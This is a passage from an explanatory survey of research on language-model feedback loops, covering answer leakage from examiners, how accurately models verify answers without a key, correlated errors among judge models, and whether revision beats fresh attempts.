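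The loop reached only 94.9%. If its performer started from the same 73.0%, it corrected about 81% of its errors, fewer than pure elimination would have corrected. The performer may stick to rejected answers even more than in chess, because the StrategyQA prompt includes an instruction not to repeat mistakes that applies only after the performer's turns for questions run out. The examiner can also make mistakes even though it can see the answer. It is instructed to criticize any broken rule, so it might reject a correct "yes" that lacks the required statement of confidence. If the performer trusts this rejection, it will switch to the wrong answer.

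Newer models also fail to eliminate options. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave performers up to ten attempts at multiple-choice questions with four or ten options, enough to try every one. The models often kept returning to one or two choices, and some questions remained unsolved. In one example, Llama-4-Scout named wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. After feedback criticising it for settling on one well-known crop, it answered wheat again.

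Elimination is harder in chess, but a position may have fewer plausible answers than it seems. A checkmating move must give check, and in the position from the printed dialogue only seven of White's legal moves do. The performer tried three moves, all of them checks. A performer that tried only checks, in random order, would find the mate within five attempts about 71% of the time. Other positions have more or fewer checks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the loop could have reached its 62.6% on chess without useful explanations.

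On GSM8K, by contrast, the answer can be almost any number, so ruling out wrong answers explains almost none of the gain. The loop beat step-by-step prompting by 7 points, which could come from hints, useful feedback or another attempt.

### The same procedure with and without the answer key

In a 2023 experiment, Huang and colleagues ran the same correction procedure with and without an answer key. The experiment also included GPT-4 and a third test, HotpotQA. The researchers used the key only to decide when to stop, so the models' reviews of their own answers could not reveal the correct answers.

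The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Test | Single answer | With the key | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
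| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

All the scores rose, but only with the answer key. GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets, but GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each, so its two-point gain on GSM8K amounts to four questions. Each model answered only 100 HotpotQA questions. The researchers also tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 without the key. None raised accuracy, although the best prompt for GPT-4-Turbo came within half a point of its single-answer score on both tests.

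The elimination formula predicts GPT-3.5's result on CommonSenseQA quite well. Each question has five options, and two rounds of correction allow three answers. Starting from 75.8%, random guessing without repeats would reach 87.9%, close to the measured 89.7%. The formula predicts 91.0% for GPT-4, but it scored 85.5%. GPT-4 changed its answers less often, which Huang and colleagues suggest may reflect greater confidence in them. This made it less likely to replace correct answers when no answer key was available, but it also limited how much it could gain from a key.

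GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell 34 points after two rounds of review without an answer key to stop it from changing right answers. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them. GPT-4's score on GSM8K rose 2 points with the key and fell 6.5 without it, so most of the difference came from right answers that the model changed to wrong ones when it had to judge them itself.

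*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found the same effect in five more models, which kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers when told truthfully whether each answer was right.

### Does the answer also improve the explanations?

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the answer key affected only when the procedure stopped. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) kept the verdicts truthful in every condition and varied what the examiner knew. The performer had up to ten attempts. A program checked each answer, and the examiner wrote feedback only on wrong ones. Depending on the condition, the examiner saw no reference answer, the correct final answer or, on some tasks, a full solution. The researchers tested every performer and examiner pairing of four open models from Google's Gemma 4 family.

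Putting the correct answer in the examiner's prompt made a large difference on Linguini, a set of language puzzles in which the solver must work out unfamiliar rules. The share of puzzles solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. On ARC-AGI-1, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, that share rose only from 36.2% to 40.8%.

For olympiad-level maths and competitive programming, Cupiał and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the ten attempts, so the score is also higher when the performer finds the answer earlier. In maths, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 47.5% when the examiner had the final answer, and a full solution did no better, at 47.1%. In programming, giving the examiner a reference solution raised accuracy only slightly, from 54.7% to 55.6%. Even without that solution, the examiner could see which software tests the performer's program had failed.

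Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the extra information helps when the examiner would otherwise struggle to work out the correction. The result is least informative about ordinary use in these cases, because a user with a hard new question has no answer to give the examiner.

The rise on Linguini may come from better explanations or from leakage, where the examiner's reply reveals confidential information that makes the problem trivial. To measure leakage, Cupiał and colleagues had another language model check each reply against the solution and the performer's answer. It flagged leaks in at most 5% of replies on the two tasks they checked, maths and Linguini. Examiners without the answer leaked less often than those that had it, and the difference was mostly among smaller models.

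A 5% chance of a leak per reply can add up over a long conversation. A performer that uses all ten attempts receives nine replies. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The true figure could be much lower, because 5% was the highest rate and many conversations end early. But a low rate per reply doesn't rule out that leakage caused part of the 27-point rise.

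The condition without a reference answer was also easier than real use, because the program still checked whether each answer was right. A rules-only examiner has to judge this itself before it can explain anything.

### How the answer reaches the performer

An explanation can reveal the answer without stating it. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which students match causes with effects. The feedback doesn't name the correct option, but it explains the pairings in enough detail to rule out all the others.

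Cupiał and colleagues give a similar example from ARC-AGI-1. The output should contain four copies of a coloured shape arranged in a cross, but the performer has turned some of them the wrong way. The examiner tells it how to turn each copy: the left one stays as it is, the top one turns 90 degrees clockwise, the right one 180 and the bottom one 270. The performer then only has to draw the result. The examiner has no reference grid to leak, so it has evidently worked out the rule itself, but it has also done most of the solving. A high score for such a pair may show mainly that the examiner is good at the puzzles.

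The examiner's replies to clarifying questions can give the performer more information than its rejections do. A rejection removes one option, while a truthful reply to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can remove half of them. Two such replies would identify one penguin out of four, and five would identify one chess move out of 32. Diallo and colleagues forbid the examiner to reveal the answer, but it's unclear whether that rules out answering a question such as "Should I be looking at queen captures?" In their penguin prompt, they instruct the examiner to reply to the question without giving the correct answer, and then to restate the original problem. Their chess prompt has no separate instructions for replying to questions. In the printed chess dialogue, they cut off the examiner's reply after its opening words, so readers can't check it for hints.

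The rules can also leak the answer if someone writes them while looking at it. For the question about sunlight in the Black Sea, a rule could require the response to compare the sea's depth with the depth at which light fades, which would supply most of the reasoning. The performer reads the rules before it starts, so such a leak could raise even its first score, and that increase would not count as a gain from feedback. Rule-Guided Feedback avoids this problem by using one list of rules for every question in a task.

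### Can researchers prevent or measure leakage?

The simplest safeguard is to tell the examiner to keep the answer secret. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) marks the answer and solution "DO NOT disclose" in the examiner's prompt. Four of the researchers read samples of the feedback and passed it if it suited the performer's attempt, did not contradict the reference solution and did not reveal the answer. Feedback from GPT-4o passed 85.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models and 58.1% for the smaller one.

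These pass rates give only an upper limit on leakage, because a reply could fail for any of the three reasons. GPT-4o's leakage rate can't have been higher than 14.2%, and was probably well below that. The researchers list its common faults as criticising correct work, repeating earlier feedback and treating the reference solution as the only valid method. None of these is a leak, but they show that an examiner can have the answer and still give bad advice.

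Jiang and colleagues used a filter as well as the instruction. Their examiner received the final answer and, where available, a full solution. A program then replaced the correct answer with "[masked]" wherever it found it in the examiner's feedback. On multiple-choice questions, the program looked for the correct option's letter in its various forms, and on trivia questions, it looked for every accepted version of the answer. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) likewise masked any passage that revealed the answer.

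A filter that masks final answers can leave the rest of the solution in the feedback. If the feedback reads "add 36 and 6 to get [masked]", the performer can easily work out the missing number. Jiang and colleagues saw this problem in their task of multiplying two five-digit numbers. A standard method is to add up smaller products, so an examiner that revealed those products would leave the performer only an addition. Jiang and colleagues therefore masked the smaller products as well. In other maths tasks they deliberately kept the intermediate steps, because removing them would have made the feedback less useful.

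People who build tutoring systems face a similar choice, since a tutor that gives away the solution leaves the student with nothing to work out. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines leakage as stating the answer without permission, giving the decisive calculation, or narrowing the search so much that the student no longer has to find the key step. The system it proposes releases a reply only if it passes a check. The same reply may be acceptable later in the lesson, once the tutor has permission to show a worked solution.

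A tutor can also check its own draft. In *Beyond the Hint*, Burleigh, Han and Dicerbo (2025) had a model criticise its own replies during conversations that assess students. This reduced inappropriate hints by 90.7% in synthetic conversations, but by only 24% to 75% in data from a high-school maths pilot. This gap is a reason to test safeguards on the kind of conversations they will be used in. Learning Commons' *Withholding Answers*, released in July 2026, uses GPT-5.4 to check whether feedback on school writing does the student's thinking for them. According to its documentation, models tuned to be as helpful as possible tend to drift towards supplying the evidence or a full revision.

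Leakage rates depend heavily on how a leak is defined. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, counts it as a leak when a tutor reveals part of the answer, an important intermediate result or a near-equivalent form. If the question is 2 × 12, a tutor that writes "20 + 4" has leaked the answer. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) counts a hint as a leak only if it states the final answer or a mathematically equivalent value, so a partial setup doesn't count. A hint that gives away most of a solution could therefore be a leak under the first definition but not the second.

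An even narrower test is to search the tutor's hints for the exact answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) found it in up to about 8% of hints from a Llama tutor with 8 billion parameters and about 2% from one with 70 billion, although both had instructions not to reveal it. Some of these matches were false positives, and the hints that helped students reach the right answer rarely contained it. This suggests that openly stated answers did not cause most of the improvement, but the test could not detect the subtler leaks described above.

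A more direct test is whether a reader can recover the answer from the feedback. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied this test to hints for questions about images. A model that could see the answers wrote example hints. The researchers discarded the 2.6% that still failed checks after editing and trained a hint generator on the rest. They then gave other models the four answer options and a generated hint, but neither the image nor the question. These models did no better with the hint than with the options alone, and no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

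Researchers could run the same test on examiner feedback to catch wording that points to one option. The test could miss a hint that makes sense only alongside the question, so a full check would also need a reader that sees the question and the feedback but not the performer's failed attempts.

None of these safeguards removes the information in the verdict. Even if the feedback is perfectly filtered, receiving it reveals that the last answer was wrong, which on a yes-or-no question is enough to determine the correct one.

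### When is it reasonable to give the examiner the answer?

A tutor normally has the answer key. The goal is for the student to learn, so the relevant test is how the student does later without the tutor. It is just as reasonable for the examiner to have the answers when producing training data. Training questions often come with answers, and feedback based on them can help a model write corrected solutions to learn from. Researchers can then test the trained model on new questions without an examiner.

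Examiners that are given the answer are also useful for measuring how well performers use feedback. A poor examiner would make every performer look bad, so it makes sense to give the examiner as much help as possible. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o as an examiner with access to the answers, and found differences between performers that first attempts did not show. On modified competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math led Llama-3.1-70B by 30.3% to 25.4% on the first attempt. After two rounds of feedback, Llama-3.1-70B led by 55.2% to 48.3%.

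These uses don't require the loop to solve a problem nobody has solved. Rule-Guided Feedback, however, aims to improve the answers themselves, so the examiner should have only the information it would have in actual use.

An examiner can sometimes judge answers correctly without an answer key. If a chess program checked the moves, a loop could reject wrong ones as reliably in an unsolved position as in a solved one, so elimination would be a legitimate way to find the answer. No such program exists for StrategyQA, so the examiner would have to judge from its own knowledge whether "yes" or "no" was right.

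Diallo and colleagues could have measured how much of the gain comes from the reference answer by removing it from the examiner's prompt and running the loop again, but they report no such test. Their results on the four tasks with an answer key therefore don't show how well the loop would work when the answer is unknown.

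## Can an examiner without the answer tell right from wrong?

An examiner without the answer can often tell right from wrong, but its accuracy depends heavily on the task and the model. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer on two of four puzzle tasks. In November 2026, six newer models accepted about 1% of faulty programs and rejected 4% to 6% of correct ones. Long proofs, factual questions and open-ended writing are still harder to check.

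### What a fallible examiner can achieve

Verifier gain compares the performer's own accuracy, *p*, with the share of accepted answers that are right. If the examiner accepts right answers with probability *t* (one minus the false rejection rate) and wrong ones with probability *f*, each fresh attempt ends the loop with a right answer with probability *pt* and with a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The share is therefore

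*pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The formula is easier to use with odds. The examiner multiplies the odds of a right answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *t*/*f*. If *t* is 90% and *f* is 10%, the odds rise ninefold, which raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 90%, or from 5% to 32%. If *t* is smaller than *f*, the examiner lowers the odds.

False rejections do little harm in this calculation. The performer can always try again, so they only raise the average number of attempts, which is 1/[*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. In a real loop they can do more harm, since the performer may change a right answer to a wrong one while revising it, or run out of turns.

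The formula also treats all questions as equally hard. If the performer can't solve a question, any answer the examiner accepts is wrong, and every extra turn gives it another chance to accept one. With *f* at 10% and independent verdicts, the examiner accepts at least one of five wrong answers 41% of the time, and at least one of fifteen 79% of the time. When *t* exceeds *f*, a mix of easy and hard questions therefore gives a lower score than the formula predicts from their average difficulty.

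On yes-or-no questions, the examiner must be much more accurate than the condition *t* > *f* suggests. Suppose the performer switches its answer after a rejection and the loop then stops. The final answer is right exactly when the examiner's verdict was correct, so the loop is only as accurate as the examiner. GPT-4 scores 73.0% on StrategyQA with direct prompting, so a rules-only examiner would have to give the correct verdict more than 73.0% of the time to improve on that score.

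### GPT-4 as its own examiner

Stechly and colleagues ran GPT-4 in both roles on 100 problems each from the Game of 24, graph colouring and two planning tasks, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, the performer plans how to stack blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but replaces the familiar names with unrelated words, such as "succumb" for one action. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and the performer saw all its earlier attempts and the criticism of them. The researchers measured the examiner's error rates separately, on 500 to 4,100 verdicts per task.

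The table gives percentages. The last column comes from putting the first score and the two error rates into the formula.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | In the loop | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 20.7 | 10.4 | 29 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 95.8 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 75 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 97.1 | 0.5 | 19 |

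In graph colouring, the examiner was more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, so the formula correctly predicts a decline. The examiner's overall accuracy was 72.4%, but most of the proposed colourings were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored 76.4%. In Mystery Blocksworld, the examiner rejected 100 of 103 right plans. The formula's prediction of 19% is of little use there, because the examiner accepts fewer than one answer in a hundred and the loop will usually run out of rounds before it accepts one.

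The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. The examiner was far more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, yet the score fell from 5% to 3%, a difference of two puzzles out of 100. The turn limit isn't the main reason, because at these error rates the examiner would accept an answer within 15 attempts about 89% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that the puzzles differ in difficulty. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance on every puzzle, 15 fresh attempts with a sound checker would solve 54% of them, but they solved only 28%. GPT-4 must therefore have had almost no chance on many puzzles, and on those the examiner had almost only wrong answers to accept or reject. The examiner's error rates may also be too low, because Stechly and colleagues measured them on puzzles 1 to 1,000 of a list that runs from easy to hard for people, but ran the loop only on puzzles 901 to 1,000.

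These corrections lower the prediction, but probably not to 3%. At the measured error rates, the examiner should have accepted about four right answers on the first attempt alone, so the later rounds added nothing measurable. Stechly and colleagues attribute this to misleading critiques. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 tended to suggest incorrect solutions. In graph colouring, it objected to links that did not exist and often missed the real conflict. In planning, it made false claims about whether an action was possible. These comments went into the performer's next prompt and could steer it away from a right answer. The formula ignores this effect because it assumes *p* stays the same on every attempt.

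GPT-4's verdicts did not always follow from its own calculations either. When the researchers showed it only expressions equal to 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%. The loop helped only on Blocksworld, where it still fell well short of the prediction. Scores rose on all four tasks when a sound checker replaced GPT-4 as examiner.

### Does a different model make a better examiner?

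A model that gets a question wrong because of a false belief is likely to still hold that belief when it checks the answer. Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters with 37 open models from seven families (sets of related models, such as the different sizes of Llama 3), ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine test sets covered Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, school and competition maths, everyday knowledge, and exam questions in science and social science. Each examiner saw the question and the proposed answer, and had to reason step by step before giving a verdict.

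The researchers first checked whether verifier gain predicts real improvement. They paired 12 models in all 144 combinations and had the performer generate new answers, without feedback, until the examiner accepted one, up to ten attempts. The measured improvement followed the predicted gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

The main comparison used 21 post-trained models, which had been trained further after their initial training on text. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked answers from its own model family, and largest when it checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reasoning-focused post-training raised the Qwen3 models' own accuracy by 35.4% on average but reduced their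 gains from checking their own answers.

One possible reason is that these models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

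The researchers also measured how similar the models' written solutions were. The more similar the performer's and examiner's solutions were, the more wrong answers the examiner accepted, and across families the gain shrank as similarity grew. Family labels are only a rough guide to similarity because the four models counted as DeepSeek are Qwen models trained further on DeepSeek's output, so some "cross-family" pairs are closely related.

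Part of the cross-family advantage may come from the choice of performers. A perfect examiner can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points when the performer is right 90% of the time, but by up to 60 when it is right 40% of the time. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong performer, but when it checks models from other families, some of them are weaker. A strong performer's mistakes may also be harder for any examiner to spot.

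*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations in a test on questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, without knowing which model had written each one. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each examiner was overall and how easy each performer's errors were to accept. All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, an examiner that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

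The size of this bias depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) finds little or no bias when models decide whether to accept a fix that a program has confirmed. Earlier studies it reviews found the clearest bias when models scored or compared free-form writing.

Replacing the examiner with a different model does not always help, though. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Reviews by GPT-5.4 and by Claude in a new session did not differ significantly in score, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude.

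One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also could not confirm that all the Claude records were unedited model output, which weakens the comparison.

### Why a panel of examiners is worth less than its size suggests

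If two examiners tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds little. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people.

The calculation starts from the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if one model's mistakes say nothing about another's and 1 if they always err together. With *k* examiners and an average correlation *c*, the panel is worth

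*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*c*]

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better on all three sets of sentence questions.

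These items exaggerate the problem for questions with a clear answer, because Kohli drew two thirds of them from items on which people disagreed moderately or strongly. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable alternative readings. However, the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a separate test that asked which of two replies was better.

Models from different families don't always make more independent mistakes than models from the same family. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models from the same family shared more errors in one collection of paired answers but slightly fewer in another. The ten examiners in that study were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Better models may not solve this problem. Song cites an analysis of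 more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in which larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

A test of a performer and examiner loop should measure how often the examiner accepts the performer's own wrong answers. An examiner can do well on a general collection of wrong answers and still miss the errors it shares with the performer.

### Current examiners do well on short code

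*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models on short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each program met its requirement. When they gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of correct ones. When they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix, as an examiner in a loop might, they accepted 0.8% and rejected 5.9%.

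Those figures use labels that Farrag corrected after finding many errors in the tests. Before the corrections, the false rejection rates were 10.6% and 16.0%. Many of the rejected programs that had been labelled correct had real faults, such as failing on very large numbers. One round of checks found 39 faulty programs, and for 29 of them, a model that rejected the program had already named the fault. Errors in an answer key can therefore make an examiner look worse than it is, and an examiner given the key might have repeated those errors.

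Farrag repeated an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), in which Jin and Chen used five older models. Under the original scoring, the older models rejected 60.7% of correct programs when they had to explain and fix, while the newer models rejected 20.3%. So the improvement doesn't come only from the corrected labels.

The explanations were also much better than GPT-4's had been. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, the fix they proposed passed the tests 93.1% of the time. Other language models graded the explanations and marked 99.5% of them as identifying the planted fault. False rejections still did damage, since 35 of the 121 edits proposed for programs with no known fault failed the tests or did not run.

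Results on hardware designs vary more. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of circuit descriptions, each with a correct and a faulty version. The models saw one version at a time and could not simulate it. Eleven of the 12 accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

The next table shows what these error rates would mean for a performer that is right 60% of the time. The last two columns use the formula and assume that each attempt is fresh and all questions are equally hard.

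| Examiner and task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, short programs, with explanation and fix | 0.8% | 5.9% | 99% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, hardware | 3.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, hardware | 3.5% | 28.9% | 97% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1, hardware | 1.8% | 58.8% | 97% | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, hardware | 26.3% | 41.2% | 77% | 2.2 |

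GPT-4.1 is nearly as good an examiner as Claude Haiku 5.5 when measured by verifier gain. It would be much worse in a loop with revisions, because it would send back more than half of the right answers with complaints about nonexistent faults. Mahmud found that false rejections often came from the model misapplying rules of the hardware language or inventing requirements. A performer that acts on such a complaint may break a working design.

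Some of these false rejections are easy to prevent. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, and in 15 replies a model gave a verdict and then a reason that supported the opposite one. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when the prompt required the reason first and a step-by-step trace of the circuit. Asking the same question five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because the five verdicts were identical on 93% to 94% of the designs.

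The low false acceptance rates may not hold for every performer. Mahmud's models missed 28 of 504 real faults from code-writing models, but only 9 of 504 artificial faults in the same designs. In a loop, every wrong answer is a real mistake by a model. Most of the real faults in this test came from Qwen2.5-Coder, and a stronger performer's mistakes could be harder to find.

### Proofs, long tasks and open-ended answers are harder

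An examiner can trace the few things a short program does, but a long proof has many steps, and one unjustified step can invalidate everything after it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded, without giving the models a reference solution or marking guide. Their balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong proofs equal weight, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

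Whether 87.7% is good enough depends on how often the performer is right. If the examiner made both kinds of error at the same rate, then by the formula about 91% of accepted proofs would be right when the performer was right 60% of the time, but only 64% when the performer was right 20% of the time. The examiner's acceptances are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where the performer is right least often, even if the examiner's error rates stay the same.

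Naik and colleagues describe two typical ways an examiner misses an error. It repeats the flawed argument and approves it, or it finds a gap, fills it in and credits the proof with the missing step. A stricter prompt can make the examiner less accurate. One that required step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began to reject correct proofs.

Combining different prompts worked better. The researchers called the same model 12 times, five times with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, such as one for checking each use of a theorem, and accepted a proof if at least eight verdicts were positive. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three test sets. The contrast with Mahmud's repeated votes suggests that extra checks help when they test for different things.

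Grading proofs with partial credit is harder than passing or failing them. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had models mark 48 solutions with planted errors from 0 to 7. They then measured agreement with expert grades, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, no model's agreement exceeded 0.53. With both, agreement was still below 0.70, compared with 0.76 between two human experts. Both proof studies used models that are no longer the newest, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these results may understate what current examiners can do. If the performer can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it and the examiner's judgment matters less.

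Long computer tasks pose a similar problem, because the examiner has to follow a record of many actions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed. The model scored the successful attempt higher 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result varied with how finely it scored and how many checks the researchers combined. Choosing the better of two attempts differs from an examiner's job, because both attempts might be wrong.

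Factual questions are also hard to check because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains in tests of knowledge than in maths and logic. Davidson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Qwen-2 gained nothing from checking its answers to ordinary factual questions. A Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, since an examiner can test a completed grid by looking for repeated numbers. Matrix multiplication is exact too, but Lu and colleagues found smaller gains there, and they point out that checking a product offers no comparable shortcut.

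In open-ended work, even qualified people may disagree about what counts as right. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but all three failed the written judgment. Grades from language models often differed from those of the official examining committee, even though the grading method they describe gives the model a reference answer. In this kind of work, an examiner with a reference answer must still decide whether a different argument is also a good one.

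## Does feedback help more than simply trying again?

Feedback helps more than another attempt when it contains something the performer doesn't already know and can use. Otherwise, in most of the experiments that made the comparison, new attempts that ignored the failed answer did about as well or better with the same amount of compute. A loop combines extra attempts, a verdict on each one and an explanation of what is wrong. If researchers only compare the loop with a single answer, they can't tell how much of any improvement comes from the feedback, so they have to remove the parts one at a time.

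### How one round of revision changes accuracy

Retention is the share of right answers that a round of revision leaves right, and recovery is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If the performer's accuracy before the round is *p*, its accuracy afterwards is

*p* × retention + (1 − *p*) × recovery

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, for example, Mistral-Large initially got 75.0% of its answers right. When told whether each answer was right, it kept 97.8% of the right ones and corrected 17.1% of the wrong ones. The rule gives 0.750 × 0.978 + 0.250 × 0.171 = 0.776, which matches the accuracy the researchers measured.

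Revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. This happens when *p* is below

recovery / (recovery + 1 − retention)

Revision can help a weak performer and harm a strong one, even if both correct wrong answers and spoil right ones at the same rates, because the strong performer has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), eight open models checked and revised their own answers without outside help. On average, they corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of the initially right ones. At these rates, revision would help a performer that starts below about 73% accuracy and harm one that starts above it. The rates differ between models and tasks, so 73% is an illustration, not a general threshold.

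A loop that stops at every right answer removes this risk, because retention is then 100%.

### What a single "right" or "wrong" is worth

The Amazon researchers behind *Reflection or Re-Generation?* measured revision first with no outside information and then with a truthful verdict. They used five models and three tasks:

- 709 maths items, each with a problem, a chosen answer that may be wrong, and four lines of reasoning, one of which leads to that answer;
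- 908 film reviews, for which the model had to estimate the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10;
- 250 questions about the order and timing of events.

Each model answered once, then saw its answer again and could keep or change it. Accuracy on the maths items changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. On the film reviews, the average squared error rose for all five models, by 5% to 29%. Human annotators who followed the same procedure improved on all three tasks. Their accuracy on the maths items rose from 83% to 88%.

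The researchers also compared revision with a second answer written without access to the first, repeating each condition ten times. They report that revision never did significantly better, but their results contain one exception. On the questions about events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% with a new answer. On the maths items, the same model did significantly worse with revision. Two later models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each lost about a point or less on the maths items when they revised.

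On the maths items, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they were not choosing answers to revise at random. The update rule helps to explain why this wasn't enough. A performer with 75% accuracy has three right answers for every wrong one. If only a third of its changes to wrong answers produce the right one, it must change wrong answers nine times as often as right ones to keep its accuracy from falling.

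Part of the harm came from the wording of the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with another annotator's answer. When the researchers instead told models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and still lost accuracy, but less of it.

In the second experiment, the researchers told each model whether its first answer to each maths question was right. They gave no explanation, and the model could still change an answer it had been told was right. The table shows percentage scores for four of the models. The last column shows what each would have scored by keeping every right answer and replacing each wrong one with a random choice from the other three options.

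| Model | First answer | Revised with no signal | Revised after "right" or "wrong" | Wrong answers corrected | Keep and guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.0 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 17.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 16.8 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 79.1 | 86.5 | 33.4 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 37.2 | 88.6 |

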